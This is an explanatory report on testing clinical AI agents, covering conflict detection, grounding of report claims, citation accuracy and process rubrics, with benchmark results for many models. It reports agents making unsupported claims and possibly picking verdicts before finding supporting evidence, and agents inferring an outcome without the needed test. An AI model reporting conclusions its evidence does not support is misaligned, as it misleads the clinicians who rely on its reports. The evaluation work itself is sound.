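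The extraction step caused most of this loss. For example, it might record a remark about skipping a particular drug as a general lifestyle habit and omit the drug's name, so the comparison step couldn't detect the discrepancy. Of the 205 discrepancies the model caught from accurate summaries, it classified 176 as gaps and only 29 as contradictions, so the results concern missing information more than direct conflict. A language model also wrote the invented conversations and decided which were dangerous, and no clinician checked those labels.

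GPT-5.4, a newer model, did worse, flagging 73.3% of the discrepancies when working from accurate summaries and 56.4% in the full pipeline. Pugh and colleagues attribute this to the model being more cautious about raising flags. A hospital that upgrades its model should therefore rerun this kind of test.

Sometimes the patient's account and the measurements conflict even though both are true. In *CARE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called MIMIC-DOS from hours in intensive care when patients reported no pain and were calm or lightly sedated, but had dangerously low blood pressure for more than five minutes. The model had to predict whether the patient's organ function would get substantially worse in the next 12 hours. It did in half of the 1,000 cases, and guessing gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the two middle columns) of 50%.

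| Method | Flagged, of patients who got worse | Cleared, of those who didn't | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8% | 83.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 38.0% | 60.0% | 49.0% |
| LLaDA2.1-Flash | 93.9% | 6.9% | 50.4% |
| Majority vote of these three | 42.9% | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| CARE, with gpt-oss-120b | 52.2% | 57.0% | 54.6% |
| Random forest | 54.6% | 66.8% | 60.7% |

On their own, gpt-oss-120b rated nearly every patient as low risk and LLaDA2.1-Flash rated nearly every patient as high risk, so neither could distinguish patients who were at risk from those who weren't. In CARE, GPT-5 writes risk categories and guidance without seeing any patient's values, and a local model applies them to the record. With these two models, CARE produced a more even balance of false alarms and missed cases but improved accuracy only slightly. With the other two local models, it did no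 better than chance.

Weak predictors may be a bigger difficulty here than the conflict. The random forest, a conventional statistical model trained for the task, reached only 60.7%, which suggests that the 22 measurements in the dataset don't predict the outcome very well. The equal split also makes the methods look better than they would in the full pool of eligible hours. There, 8.7% of patients got worse, and at that rate only about one in ten of the patients CARE flagged would get worse. MIMIC-DOS is most useful for showing why studies should report false alarms and missed cases separately, since one overall score can hide an agent that always trusts the same side of the conflict.

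### Another patient's data

When a document may belong to another patient, the agent should stop and say so, even if its contents are plausible. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, a 2025 preprint, tested whether agents notice such mismatches. The agents had to copy diagnosis codes from ten emergency visits into a patient's record and could write "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure. In some batches, the researchers altered one visit by swapping in another patient's header, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the patient's age.

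Across 1.2 million tool calls, six models usually copied the codes anyway. GPT-4.1 marked a swapped header as unknown in 17.4% of runs and never caught the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swapped headers and under 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out some responses in 12.6% of cases.

These models are now old, and the instruction to copy codes may have encouraged the agents' failure. But a hospital would give an agent routine jobs like this one. A shifted age could be a typing error in the right patient's file, but the agents' failure with a swapped header is hard to excuse.

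CliniCARE-Bench's tools open one patient's record at a time, but this doesn't protect the agent from a document that was already filed under the wrong patient. Testing for this in MIMIC-IV is tricky because the notes no longer contain names, so the agent can't catch the error from a mismatched name. A tester could instead plant a scan report that contradicts the patient's history, such as one describing a normal appendix in a patient whose appendix was removed years ago.

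### Natural and planted conflicts

The conflicts in Kwon and colleagues' notes arose naturally, while researchers planted those in the coaching conversations and the emergency visits. Natural conflicts are the kind agents will meet in practice, including errors that staff have copied through several notes. But somebody has to work out what is true in each case, and sometimes the record doesn't contain the answer.

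Testers who plant conflicts in patient records know what changed and can create as many conflicts as they need, but the conflicts may be unrealistic. A changed dose in one table may contradict six other entries that a real prescribing error would also have altered, which makes the conflict easier to spot. Testers might also plant errors that hospital software would block. And if every test record contains a conflict, an agent that flags everything will look excellent.

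The tester therefore also needs unaltered records. Pugh and colleagues ran their system on 432 real coaching sessions with no planted discrepancies, and it reported no contradictions. It labelled 16.6% of its 1,124 results as gaps, and these were judged in a manual review to be real clinical content.

A reasonable compromise is to collect natural conflicts, have clinicians settle them, and plant the same patterns in other records. The tester can then make two versions of each planted conflict, one with the entry that settles it and one without. In the medication example, that entry is the note about restarting apixaban. An agent that gives the same answer to both versions didn't use the note.

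### How conflicts vanish when agents delegate

Some systems divide a long record among several agents. A lead agent assigns documents to workers, which read them and send back summaries. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how such systems handle conflicting evidence, using legal rather than medical documents. They planted 73 numerical conflicts in 11 sets of documents by changing a figure, such as a company's revenue, in some places but not others. The agents had to write a report on any red flags, but were not told to look for contradictions.

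Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, did each task twice under each of three arrangements, with similar spending.

| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Lead agent had both | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Delegation optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Delegation required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Requiring delegation helped the agents find more of the evidence, but most of it never reached the lead agent. Workers reported both figures for only 35.2% of the conflicting pairs they had collectively read. A worker's summary can be accurate but omit a number that matters only because another worker saw a different one. Drug names were lost in the same way in the coaching conversations.

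When one worker had read both figures, agents required to delegate flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, against 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, they flagged 10.0%, against 18.9%. The overall decline with required delegation came from the two GPT models, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly better when required to delegate than alone (17.8% against 15.8%). The single agents also did poorly. They read both figures in about half the cases and flagged a conflict in only a third as many.

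If the same is true of medical records, giving the notes to one worker and the laboratory tables to another is a bad choice, because neither worker would see both sides of a conflict between them. It would probably be safer to give one worker everything about the kidneys and another everything about medications, and to have each return the values it found with their dates and sources. The trace should also include the messages between agents, so that a reviewer can see whether a worker missed the conflict or the lead never received both sides of it.

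## Checking conclusions against their sources

Even when an agent has found the evidence, dealt with any conflicts and reached the right verdict, the statements in its report may not match the entries it cites. Testers therefore check the report's grounding, meaning whether identifiable passages or values in the record or a guideline support each claim.

### From a report to a list of claims

One sentence in a report can contain several facts. "Creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.3 after the CT, and the patient was not on dialysis" gives two values, their order in time and a statement about dialysis. If only the statement about dialysis is wrong, a grader who treats the sentence as one unit has to either accept the error or reject three correct facts. The grader therefore starts by splitting the report into single claims.

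In CliniCARE-Bench, software checks whether each patient, admission, ICU stay or note identifier in the report appears in the evidence that the agent retrieved during the same run. Record-identifier precision is the share of identifiers that do. This check catches invented identifiers, but it doesn't catch an agent that cites the head CT from the wrong ICU stay, because the agent did retrieve that scan.

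The grader also has to compare the content of each claim with the evidence. Chatrath and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, to check that the cited evidence concerns the right patient, hospital stay and time. The judge then labels the claim "supported" if the evidence backs it, "contradicted" if the evidence conflicts with it, or "unverifiable" if the evidence doesn't settle it. Claim-level precision is the share of claims that are supported. A true claim without a usable citation counts against the report because a reviewer would have to search for the evidence again.

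### Why a report needs two scores

Suppose an agent correctly answers "yes" for patient A in the kidney scenario, and its report makes these ten claims.

| Claim | Cited evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 71 | Patient table | Supported |
| She entered the ICU on 3 May | ICU stay | Supported |
| A doctor ordered a CT at 09:10 on 4 May | Order | Supported |
| Her creatinine was 0.9 seven months before admission | Laboratory value | Supported |
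| It was 1.1 on the evening of 4 May | Laboratory value | Supported |
| It was 1.3 on the morning of 5 May | Laboratory value | Supported |
| A value of 1.3 exceeds the threshold of 1.2 | Laboratory values and guideline | Supported |
| She received vancomycin on 4 May | Administration record | Supported |
| She received fluids before the CT | Administration record for 6 May | Unverifiable |
| Her creatinine was 0.9 again at discharge | Laboratory value of 1.2 | Contradicted |

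The record supports eight of the ten claims, so the claim-level precision is 0.8. Suppose the scenario requires six findings: the baseline, every creatinine reading in the window, the comparison with the thresholds, the patient's dialysis status, the time of the scan itself, and a radiology report that confirms it. The agent covered the first three. Finding coverage is the share of required findings that an agent's report presents or, where necessary, explicitly describes as missing. Here it is 3/6, or 0.5.

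The missing findings could change the verdict. If the scan didn't take place until the afternoon of 5 May, both readings came before it, so neither counts. If the patient was on chronic dialysis, the correct verdict would be "medically ambiguous".

Precision alone wouldn't reveal these gaps. The agent could raise its precision to 1.0 by deleting the two bad claims, or to 0.93 by adding twenty trivial true ones (28 of 30), and its coverage would still be 0.5. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because a report can address all six findings and get several of them wrong. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which deals with clinical summaries, bad claims correspond to errors of commission and missed findings to errors of omission.

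### Splitting text is error-prone

Both scores depend on how well the grader reads the report, and even splitting it into claims is difficult. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes from three US health systems into single facts. They checked what share of the facts followed from the note and what share of the note's sentences followed from the list of facts. GPT-4o judged the resulting 987,266 pairs of texts.

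The models varied widely in how they divided the same notes into facts. For discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B only 0.60. GPT-4o's facts were 97.0% accurate on these summaries, but its lists covered only 79.0% of the sentences. Experts reviewed 20 lists in detail and found only one that included everything in its note. If a grader leaves out this much when it splits an agent's report into facts, it may not check some of the report's false claims.

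The judge, GPT-4o, also made mistakes. Clinical experts labelled 1,036 of the pairs, and GPT-4o recognized 96% of the statements they considered supported. But when GPT-4o called a statement supported, the experts agreed only 86% of the time. At those error rates, if GPT-4o rated 90% of a text's statements as supported, the experts would consider only about 81% supported (0.90 × 0.86 / 0.96), provided the mix of statements is similar. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other too, with a kappa of 0.67 on the pairs that more than one of them labelled.

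All four models are now old, and current ones may do better. A tester can limit the problem by using the same model to split every system's reports and checking a sample of the splits by hand.

### VeriFact searches the whole record

A citation check covers only the evidence the agent cites. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) instead checks statements against all of a patient's notes. The software splits the notes into facts, retrieves up to 50 that seem relevant to a statement, and has Llama 3.1 70B label the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". "Not supported" covers both contradiction and partial support.

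In one example, a model-written summary correctly stated that a 77-year-old man had been put on a breathing tube, but gave worsening septic shock as the reason. VeriFact labelled this "not supported" because the nursing notes showed that staff had intubated him for a procedure.

A true claim with the wrong citation can pass this test and fail a citation check. VeriFact can also reject a true claim because its search missed the relevant note. Its agreement with clinicians improved as it retrieved more facts and was still improving at 50 facts.

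To test VeriFact, the team took 100 patients from MIMIC-III and used two summaries of each hospital stay, one by the original doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B. They split the summaries into sentences and, separately, into single claims. The latest release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements. Three clinicians checked each one against the patient's notes and labelled it, and the majority label became the reference. The 2025 preprint, which had slightly more statements, reports that labelling took the clinicians 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

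The preprint suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability, because it matched the reference up to 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5%. VeriFact's best figure rose to 93.2% in the published version, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

This comparison is unfair to the clinicians. The preprint's 92.7% is for sentences, while the 88.5% is for single claims. Also, VeriFact's figure measures agreement with a majority, which is easier to match than another individual. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. Clinicians therefore disagree with the majority about half as often as they disagree with each other.

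| Statements from model-written summaries | Agreement between clinicians | One clinician with the majority (estimate) | VeriFact with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | About 94% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | About 92% | 92.7% |

The estimates slightly overstate the clinicians' performance, since each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. On these figures, VeriFact was about as good as a clinician on sentences and probably worse on single claims. It is still useful because it can check thousands of statements without taking up clinicians' time.

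Clinicians agreed much less about which statements lacked support. Among statements that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement, so the clinicians were rarely unanimous. Some disagreement is inevitable in this group, because one dissenting vote is enough to include a statement. But VeriFact also did poorly at distinguishing "not supported" from "not addressed". Merging the two labels raised its agreement with the reference on the doctors' own summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points, but it still reached only about 79%.

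The doctors' summaries were harder to verify because the doctors had information that MIMIC-III leaves out, such as notes from ordinary wards and conversations at the bedside. A statement without support in the record may therefore be true. VeriFact also treats the notes as correct, so an error that staff copied from one note to the next can make a false statement appear supported. It checks only what a summary contains, so it can't detect omissions.

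### ArchEHR-QA tests the choice of evidence

FactEHR and VeriFact start with a statement and look for support. ArchEHR-QA, a dataset and a series of public competitions, also tests whether a system can pick out the evidence needed to answer a question. CL4Health's *ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes the practical purpose as helping clinicians answer the messages patients send through hospital websites.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025) introduced a set of 134 cases. Each case has a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it, an excerpt from the patient's notes with numbered sentences, and a clinician's answer with links to the sentences that support it. In the first competition, 29 teams submitted 75 systems (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, 2025). The 2026 version, described in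 *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), has 167 cases and four tasks. A system has to shorten the patient's question, find the smallest set of sentences needed to answer it, write an answer of at most 75 words, and link each sentence of the clinician's answer to its evidence.

The organizers score the choice of evidence and the links with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). If an answer needs four sentences and a system picks five, three of them correct, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. A single score is convenient for ranking systems, but it doesn't show whether a system missed evidence or added irrelevant sentences.

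*BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* reports one team's best scores as 58.8 out of 100 on the strict F1 for finding evidence and 81.5 on the F1 for linking. This suggests that finding support for a finished answer is much easier than deciding in advance which evidence matters. The comparison is rough because the first test had 47 cases and the second had 147, according to *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Clinicians may also reasonably disagree about which sentences belong in the smallest set of evidence. And since every case comes with a short excerpt, we can learn little from either score about finding evidence in a full record.

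### What sixteen agents cited

In CliniCARE-Bench, agents have to search the full record and cite what they find. In the August 2026 evaluation, they almost never invented an identifier. Record-identifier precision ranged from 0.985 to 1.000, so this measure can't distinguish the systems. It is still worth running because it takes little effort and a low score would be alarming.

The other two measures varied more. The table shows seven of the sixteen systems, whose developers have since released newer models.

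| Model (harness) | Claim-level precision | Finding coverage | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 0.971 | 0.768 | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Codex) | 0.964 | 0.673 | 66.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (opencode) | 0.940 | 0.767 | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (opencode) | 0.908 | 0.764 | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gemini CLI) | 0.903 | 0.604 | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 0.884 | 0.843 | 75.6% |
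| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 0.869 | 0.744 | 73.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly higher precision than Opus 5 but left out about 40% of the required findings, compared with 16% for Opus 5. A hospital that looked only at precision would prefer the less complete reports. Precision is also a weak indicator of whether the verdict is right. GPT-5.4-mini cited its evidence more accurately than Opus 5, but its verdict accuracy was 9 percentage points lower.

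Claim-level precision varied more with the harness than with the model's ability. It averaged 0.965 for Codex, 0.922 for opencode, 0.898 for Gemini CLI and 0.877 for Claude Code, and strong and weak models in the same company's harness scored almost the same. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the harness largely determines whether a reviewer can trace a claim to its evidence, while the model determines whether the verdict is correct.

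The claim about the harness is plausible but unproven. Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code each ran only their own company's models, so the differences could come from how each company trains its models to write. Six models from five other developers all scored between 0.908 and 0.940 in opencode, which suggests that the harness matters. The team also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three different harnesses, which could have settled the question, but they report only accuracy, process scores and resource use for those runs.

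The choice of judge also complicates the results, because GPT-5.5 was the only judge of claim-level precision and its own company's systems scored highest. GPT-5.5 ranked fourth of the five Codex systems, so it didn't obviously favor itself, but reports in its company's style may be easier for it to verify.

Among the unsupported claims, unverifiable ones outnumbered contradicted ones by between three and five to one. This implies that the evidence contradicted about 2% to 3% of the claims in Claude Code's reports and under 1% of those in Codex's. Chatrath and colleagues infer that the agents went beyond their evidence more often than they misread it.

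Alternatively, many of these claims may have been true but had the wrong citation. A tester could check by searching the rest of the record for each unverifiable claim, as VeriFact does. Making up a claim is a more serious problem than citing the wrong source for a true one, which better citations would fix. Clinicians often disagreed over the negative labels in VeriFact's data, so the ratio is only approximate.

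### Citing the guidelines

An audit also depends on a governing policy, such as the KDIGO guideline in the kidney scenario. CliniCARE-Bench agents cite policies by document and line number, and Chatrath and colleagues score these citations separately.

| Measure | What it is a share of | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Citation resolution | Policy citations that lead to a real document and valid lines | 0.954–1.000 |
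| Citation support | Resolved citations whose passage backs the claim | 0.467–0.814 |
| Document precision | Cited documents that govern the case | 0.764–0.899 |
| Document recall | Governing documents that the report cites | 0.407–0.703 |

Nearly all the citations pointed to an existing source, but a model with a high average can still produce many that don't. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a resolution rate of 0.984 but produced 303 citations that didn't point to an existing source, while GPT-5.5 had no such citations.

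A citation can point to a real passage that doesn't support the claim. For example, an agent might state that a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL counts as kidney injury but cite a passage in the KDIGO guideline about when to start dialysis. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest support score, and more than half of their cited passages didn't support the claim. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest score, but about a fifth of its cited passages also failed to support the claim. The true rates of support may be somewhat higher, because the judges sometimes gave no credit for claims that nearly copied the cited passage.

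The documents the systems cited mostly did apply, but the systems left out many others that also applied. Opus 5 cited 70% of the governing documents on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 41%. An omission does little harm if two guidelines give the same threshold. But if a sepsis audit needs one document for the timing rules and another for the exceptions, an agent that reads only the first may fault a team that had a valid reason for a delay. The averages also count reports with no policy citations as zero, so they don't distinguish between citing too few documents and citing none.

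Chatrath and colleagues then tested whether access to the policies affected the verdicts by running five systems on 148 cases with and without the documents. Without them, accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for GPT-5.5, rose by 2.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and didn't change for Claude Opus 4.8. None of these differences was statistically significant. Some agents also recognized more of the 14 medically ambiguous cases without the policies and others fewer, by at most three cases, although the team had expected them to recognize fewer.

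With only 148 cases, this test could easily miss a real effect of a few points. Any effect is likely to be small, because the models probably learned well-known guidelines such as KDIGO's during training and some questions include the main rules. The kidney question, for instance, explains how to choose the baseline. An agent would presumably depend much more on a hospital's own protocol, which it could not have seen, so a hospital that wants to test this would do better to use its local documents.

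### What a good citation leaves open

If agents do about as well without the guidelines, the passages they cite may have had little influence on their verdicts. Similar averages don't prove this, because the guidelines may have corrected some verdicts and made others wrong. Evidence cited from the patient's record may also have had little influence. Even a report with a claim-level precision of 1.0 can be unfaithful, because the agent may have chosen its verdict before looking for entries to support it.

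The linking task in ArchEHR-QA shows that a system can find good evidence for a conclusion it had no part in reaching. The system receives an answer that a clinician has already written and has to find the sentences that support it.

To find out whether an agent's verdict depends on a guideline, a tester could change a threshold in a copy of it, tell the agent to apply that copy, and see whether the verdict changes for patients who fall between the old and new thresholds.

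## Grading the investigation by required and forbidden steps

An agent can cite accurate evidence for every claim in its report and still skip a check that the case depends on, or draw a conclusion that the evidence doesn't allow. To catch this, a tester needs a process rubric, which lists what a sound investigation must include and what it must avoid. Clinicians wrote one for each of the 25 scenarios in CliniCARE-Bench, and each rubric applies to all 30 patients in its scenario.

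### What a rubric contains

Each rubric has four to nine required steps and three to eight forbidden ones, and the clinicians gave each step a weight of 1 or 2 points. Taking a forbidden step is a process defect. Chatrath and colleagues give three examples: inferring an outcome from a billing code alone, treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure, and claiming that one event caused another when the record doesn't support it.

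Here is an invented rubric for the kidney scenario.

| Step | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Set the baseline creatinine from the correct period | Required | 2 |
| List every creatinine reading in the 48 hours after the scan | Required | 2 |
| Establish when the scan took place | Required | 2 |
| Check whether the patient was on dialysis | Required | 2 |
| Confirm the scan in the radiology report | Required | 1 |
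| Compare the readings with both thresholds | Required | 1 |
| Treat the order time as the scan time | Forbidden | −2 |
| Infer kidney injury from a diagnosis code alone | Forbidden | −2 |
| State that the scan caused the injury | Forbidden | −1 |

An LLM judge reads the agent's report and trace to decide which steps the agent took. It uses the trace to check that the agent did the work described in the report, and it gives no credit for work that isn't in the trace. It needs the report because many forbidden steps are inferences. For example, a trace may show that the agent found a CT and a rise in creatinine, but only the report shows whether the agent attributed the rise to the CT.

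Traces can be very long, so the judge doesn't always receive them in full. The benchmark's software cuts each tool result to 12,000 characters. If the report and trace together still exceed about 500,000 characters, it splits them into chunks, and a step counts as taken if any chunk supports it. This makes it easier to get credit for required steps, but it could also penalize an agent for a forbidden step that it later corrects, such as using the order time.

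### The process score and defect-free accuracy

The process score is

max(0, (E − F) / T),

where E is the number of points earned for required steps, F is the number of points lost for forbidden steps, and T is the number of points available for required steps.

Suppose an agent audits patient A from the kidney example. It finds the baseline, lists both creatinine readings, checks for dialysis and applies the thresholds. However, it never opens the radiology report, and it counts the 48 hours from the order. It earns 7 of 10 points and loses 2 for the forbidden step, so its process score is (7 − 2)/10, or 0.5. If the scan took place an hour after the order, both readings still fall in the window and the agent's "yes" is correct.

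This agent gets no credit under defect-free accuracy, which counts a run only if the verdict is correct and the agent took no forbidden step, whether that step was worth 1 point or 2. Another agent that earned just 5 points and took no forbidden steps would also have a process score of 0.5, but it would get full credit for a correct verdict.

The example also shows how a rubric can count one mistake twice. The agent relied on the order time, so it missed the 2 points for establishing the scan time and lost 2 more for the forbidden step. A tester may want to penalize a serious error twice, but should do so deliberately.

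T ranges from 7 to 16 points across the scenarios. In one scenario, the possible penalties add up to more than the points available, but the score can't fall below zero.

### How sixteen systems scored

In the August 2026 evaluation, accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Counting defects lowered every system's score by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Several of the developers have since released newer models.

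| Model | Accuracy (rank) | Defect-free accuracy (rank) | Points lost | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% (1) | 71.3% (1) | 4.8 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% (2) | 70.0% (2) | 5.6 | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% (3) | 65.6% (4=) | 8.3 | 70.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 73.6% (4) | 64.8% (6) | 8.8 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% (5) | 67.5% (3) | 5.7 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% (6) | 59.1% (9) | 13.9 | 72.6% |
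| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% (7) | 57.9% (12) | 14.8 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9% (8) | 60.0% (8) | 11.9 | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% (9) | 65.6% (4=) | 5.5 | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.7% (10) | 58.3% (11) | 12.4 | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.7% (11) | 58.7% (10) | 10.0 | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% (12) | 60.8% (7) | 6.0 | 75.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5% (13) | 54.1% (15) | 12.4 | 69.6% |
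| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% (14) | 56.1% (13) | 10.3 | 65.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% (15) | 54.7% (14) | 11.2 | 72.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% (16) | 53.1% (16) | 12.3 | 65.9% |

GPT-5.5 had the fewest process defects among its correct verdicts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most. About 36 of GPT-5.5's 571 correct verdicts (one in sixteen) had a process defect, compared with about 111 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 545 (one in five). Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 3.4 points on accuracy alone and by 13.4 points on defect-free accuracy. GPT-5.5 was also the benchmark's main judge, though a panel of five judges gave similar overall process scores.

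The two rankings are similar, with a correlation of about 0.86, and the top two systems and the bottom one kept their places. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from seventh to twelfth, but its exact position means little because only 2.1 points separate the systems ranked eighth to twelfth on defect-free accuracy. Its gap to the leaders also widened, which is better evidence that its investigations were worse.

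Models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they investigate. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna both cost about 20 cents per case and were almost equally accurate, but Luna's process score was 10 points higher and its defect-free accuracy was 4.7 points higher. Luna made a median of 18 logged tool calls, compared with 42 for GPT-5.4-mini, so more searching didn't produce a sounder investigation.

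A similar difference appears between two generations of Claude. Chatrath and colleagues ran some experiments on a subset of 148 cases. Opus 4.8, at high reasoning effort, got 72.3% right with a process score of 69.7%. Its successor, Opus 5, got 71.6% right with a process score of 80.7%. The runs weren't designed to compare the two models, and their settings may have differed. Still, a tester who looked only at accuracy would have seen no improvement. Raising Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to high increased its process score by 4.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

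The harness, the software around the model, seems to matter little for this score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 66.6% and 66.9% in three harnesses on the same subset. This result covers only one model, but it suggests that the differences between companies' systems come more from their models than from their harnesses.

The overall ranking is also a poor guide to any single kind of audit. When Chatrath and colleagues compared every pair of systems on every scenario, the system with the lower overall accuracy did better in 30.2% of the comparisons and tied in another 12.7%. Fourteen of the sixteen systems came first or tied for first on at least one scenario. Much of this could be chance, since one case changes the score by 3.3 percentage points in a scenario with 30 patients. But some differences are too large to be chance. In an audit of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids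 in the blood, GPT-5.5 scored 90% and GPT-5.4-mini scored 23%.

### A confused patient and a missing test

In one case that Chatrath and colleagues describe in detail, a patient with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) came to the hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, a confused state that develops because the damaged liver no longer clears toxins from the blood. An episode usually has a trigger, and doctors treat the episode by treating the trigger. The audit question is whether the record shows a trigger and whether the team made the checks for other triggers that this patient's condition called for.

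The systems found good evidence of a trigger. The patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, and arrived with abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen (ascites). When someone with cirrhosis and ascites becomes confused, doctors need to sample the fluid with a needle, because an infection there is the most dangerous possible trigger. Nobody took a sample during the admission, so the record can't show whether the patient had this infection, and the reference verdict is lack of data.

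Thirteen of the sixteen systems gave a definite answer.

| Systems | Verdict | Stated confidence | Excluded infection without the test | Required steps met, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, all three Gemini models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code, MiniMax M3 | Yes | 85–100% | Yes | 1–3 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | 78–92% | No | 2–3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 88% | No | 3 |
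| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Qwen 3.7 Plus | Lack of data | 0%, 95% and 50% | No | 0 |

Seven systems concluded from blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray that the abdominal fluid was not infected, although nobody had tested the fluid. Those tests check for infections elsewhere, and a blood culture can be negative even when the abdominal fluid is infected. The rubric forbids this inference, so all seven had a process defect.

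GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to meet the requirement to escalate the case because the team had not investigated an important possible trigger, but it then answered "no" with 88% confidence. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the system identified what was missing and then failed when it chose its verdict. More charitably, "no" is a natural answer to the second half of the question, which is whether the team checked the likely triggers. The record shows that it didn't. A tester who writes a two-part question should specify which verdict applies when the parts have different answers.

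DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus returned the correct verdict, "lack of data", without completing any of the five required steps. Their reports and traces don't show how they reached it. DeepSeek V4 Pro stated 0% confidence, which may mean that its investigation failed and it returned the verdict by default. This verdict is unusual because an agent can get it right just by finding nothing.

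Defect-free accuracy would credit all three, because it checks only for forbidden steps and an agent that does no work takes none. Each of the three would get a process score of zero, which shows the problem, so a tester should report both measures.

The gap between accuracy and defect-free accuracy counts a shortcut only when it leads to a correct answer, so the seven systems that wrongly excluded infection here do not affect it. If the team had sampled the fluid and found no infection, an agent that looked only at the blood cultures could have answered correctly by the same faulty inference, and only the rubric would have revealed the fault. To learn how often a system takes shortcuts, a tester also needs the share of all its runs, right or wrong, that contain a defect.

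None of the sixteen systems met the requirement to confirm that the team had evaluated the main possible triggers, especially through the fluid test. The team never did the test, so it is unclear whether an agent could have confirmed this, or whether reporting that the test was missing should count. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. It is reasonable to suspect the same of this required step, since no system met it.

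### When a sound investigation doesn't fit the rubric

Clinicians can't foresee every good way to investigate a case, such as confirming a scan from a detailed discharge summary instead of the radiology report. Developers of other agents often recommend looser grading for this reason. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organization, describe a method in which testers describe a sound approach and an LLM judge compares the full trace with it three times. The majority verdict decides. In the study of damaged reasoning chains, Zhu and colleagues scored every chain on the same five criteria rather than on a list of steps for each question. The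 criteria were coherence, support from evidence, invented claims, completeness, and whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning.

A judge using general criteria like these would struggle with the encephalopathy case. A report that rules out infection based on two sets of cultures and a chest X-ray is coherent, cites real evidence and looks thorough. The judge can see the error only by knowing that this patient needed a fluid test. A scenario-specific rubric lists that test, but with a general rubric the judge must already know it was needed, and seven of the sixteen systems evidently didn't apply that knowledge.

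CliniCARE-Bench's rubrics are also less rigid than a fixed sequence of tool calls. They list checks and inferences, so agents can satisfy them in different orders and with different searches. Forbidden steps are especially unlikely to penalize unusual methods, because a sound investigation should rarely need an invalid inference. This supports keeping defect-free accuracy in its current form, since also requiring every listed step would reject agents that had found a good alternative.

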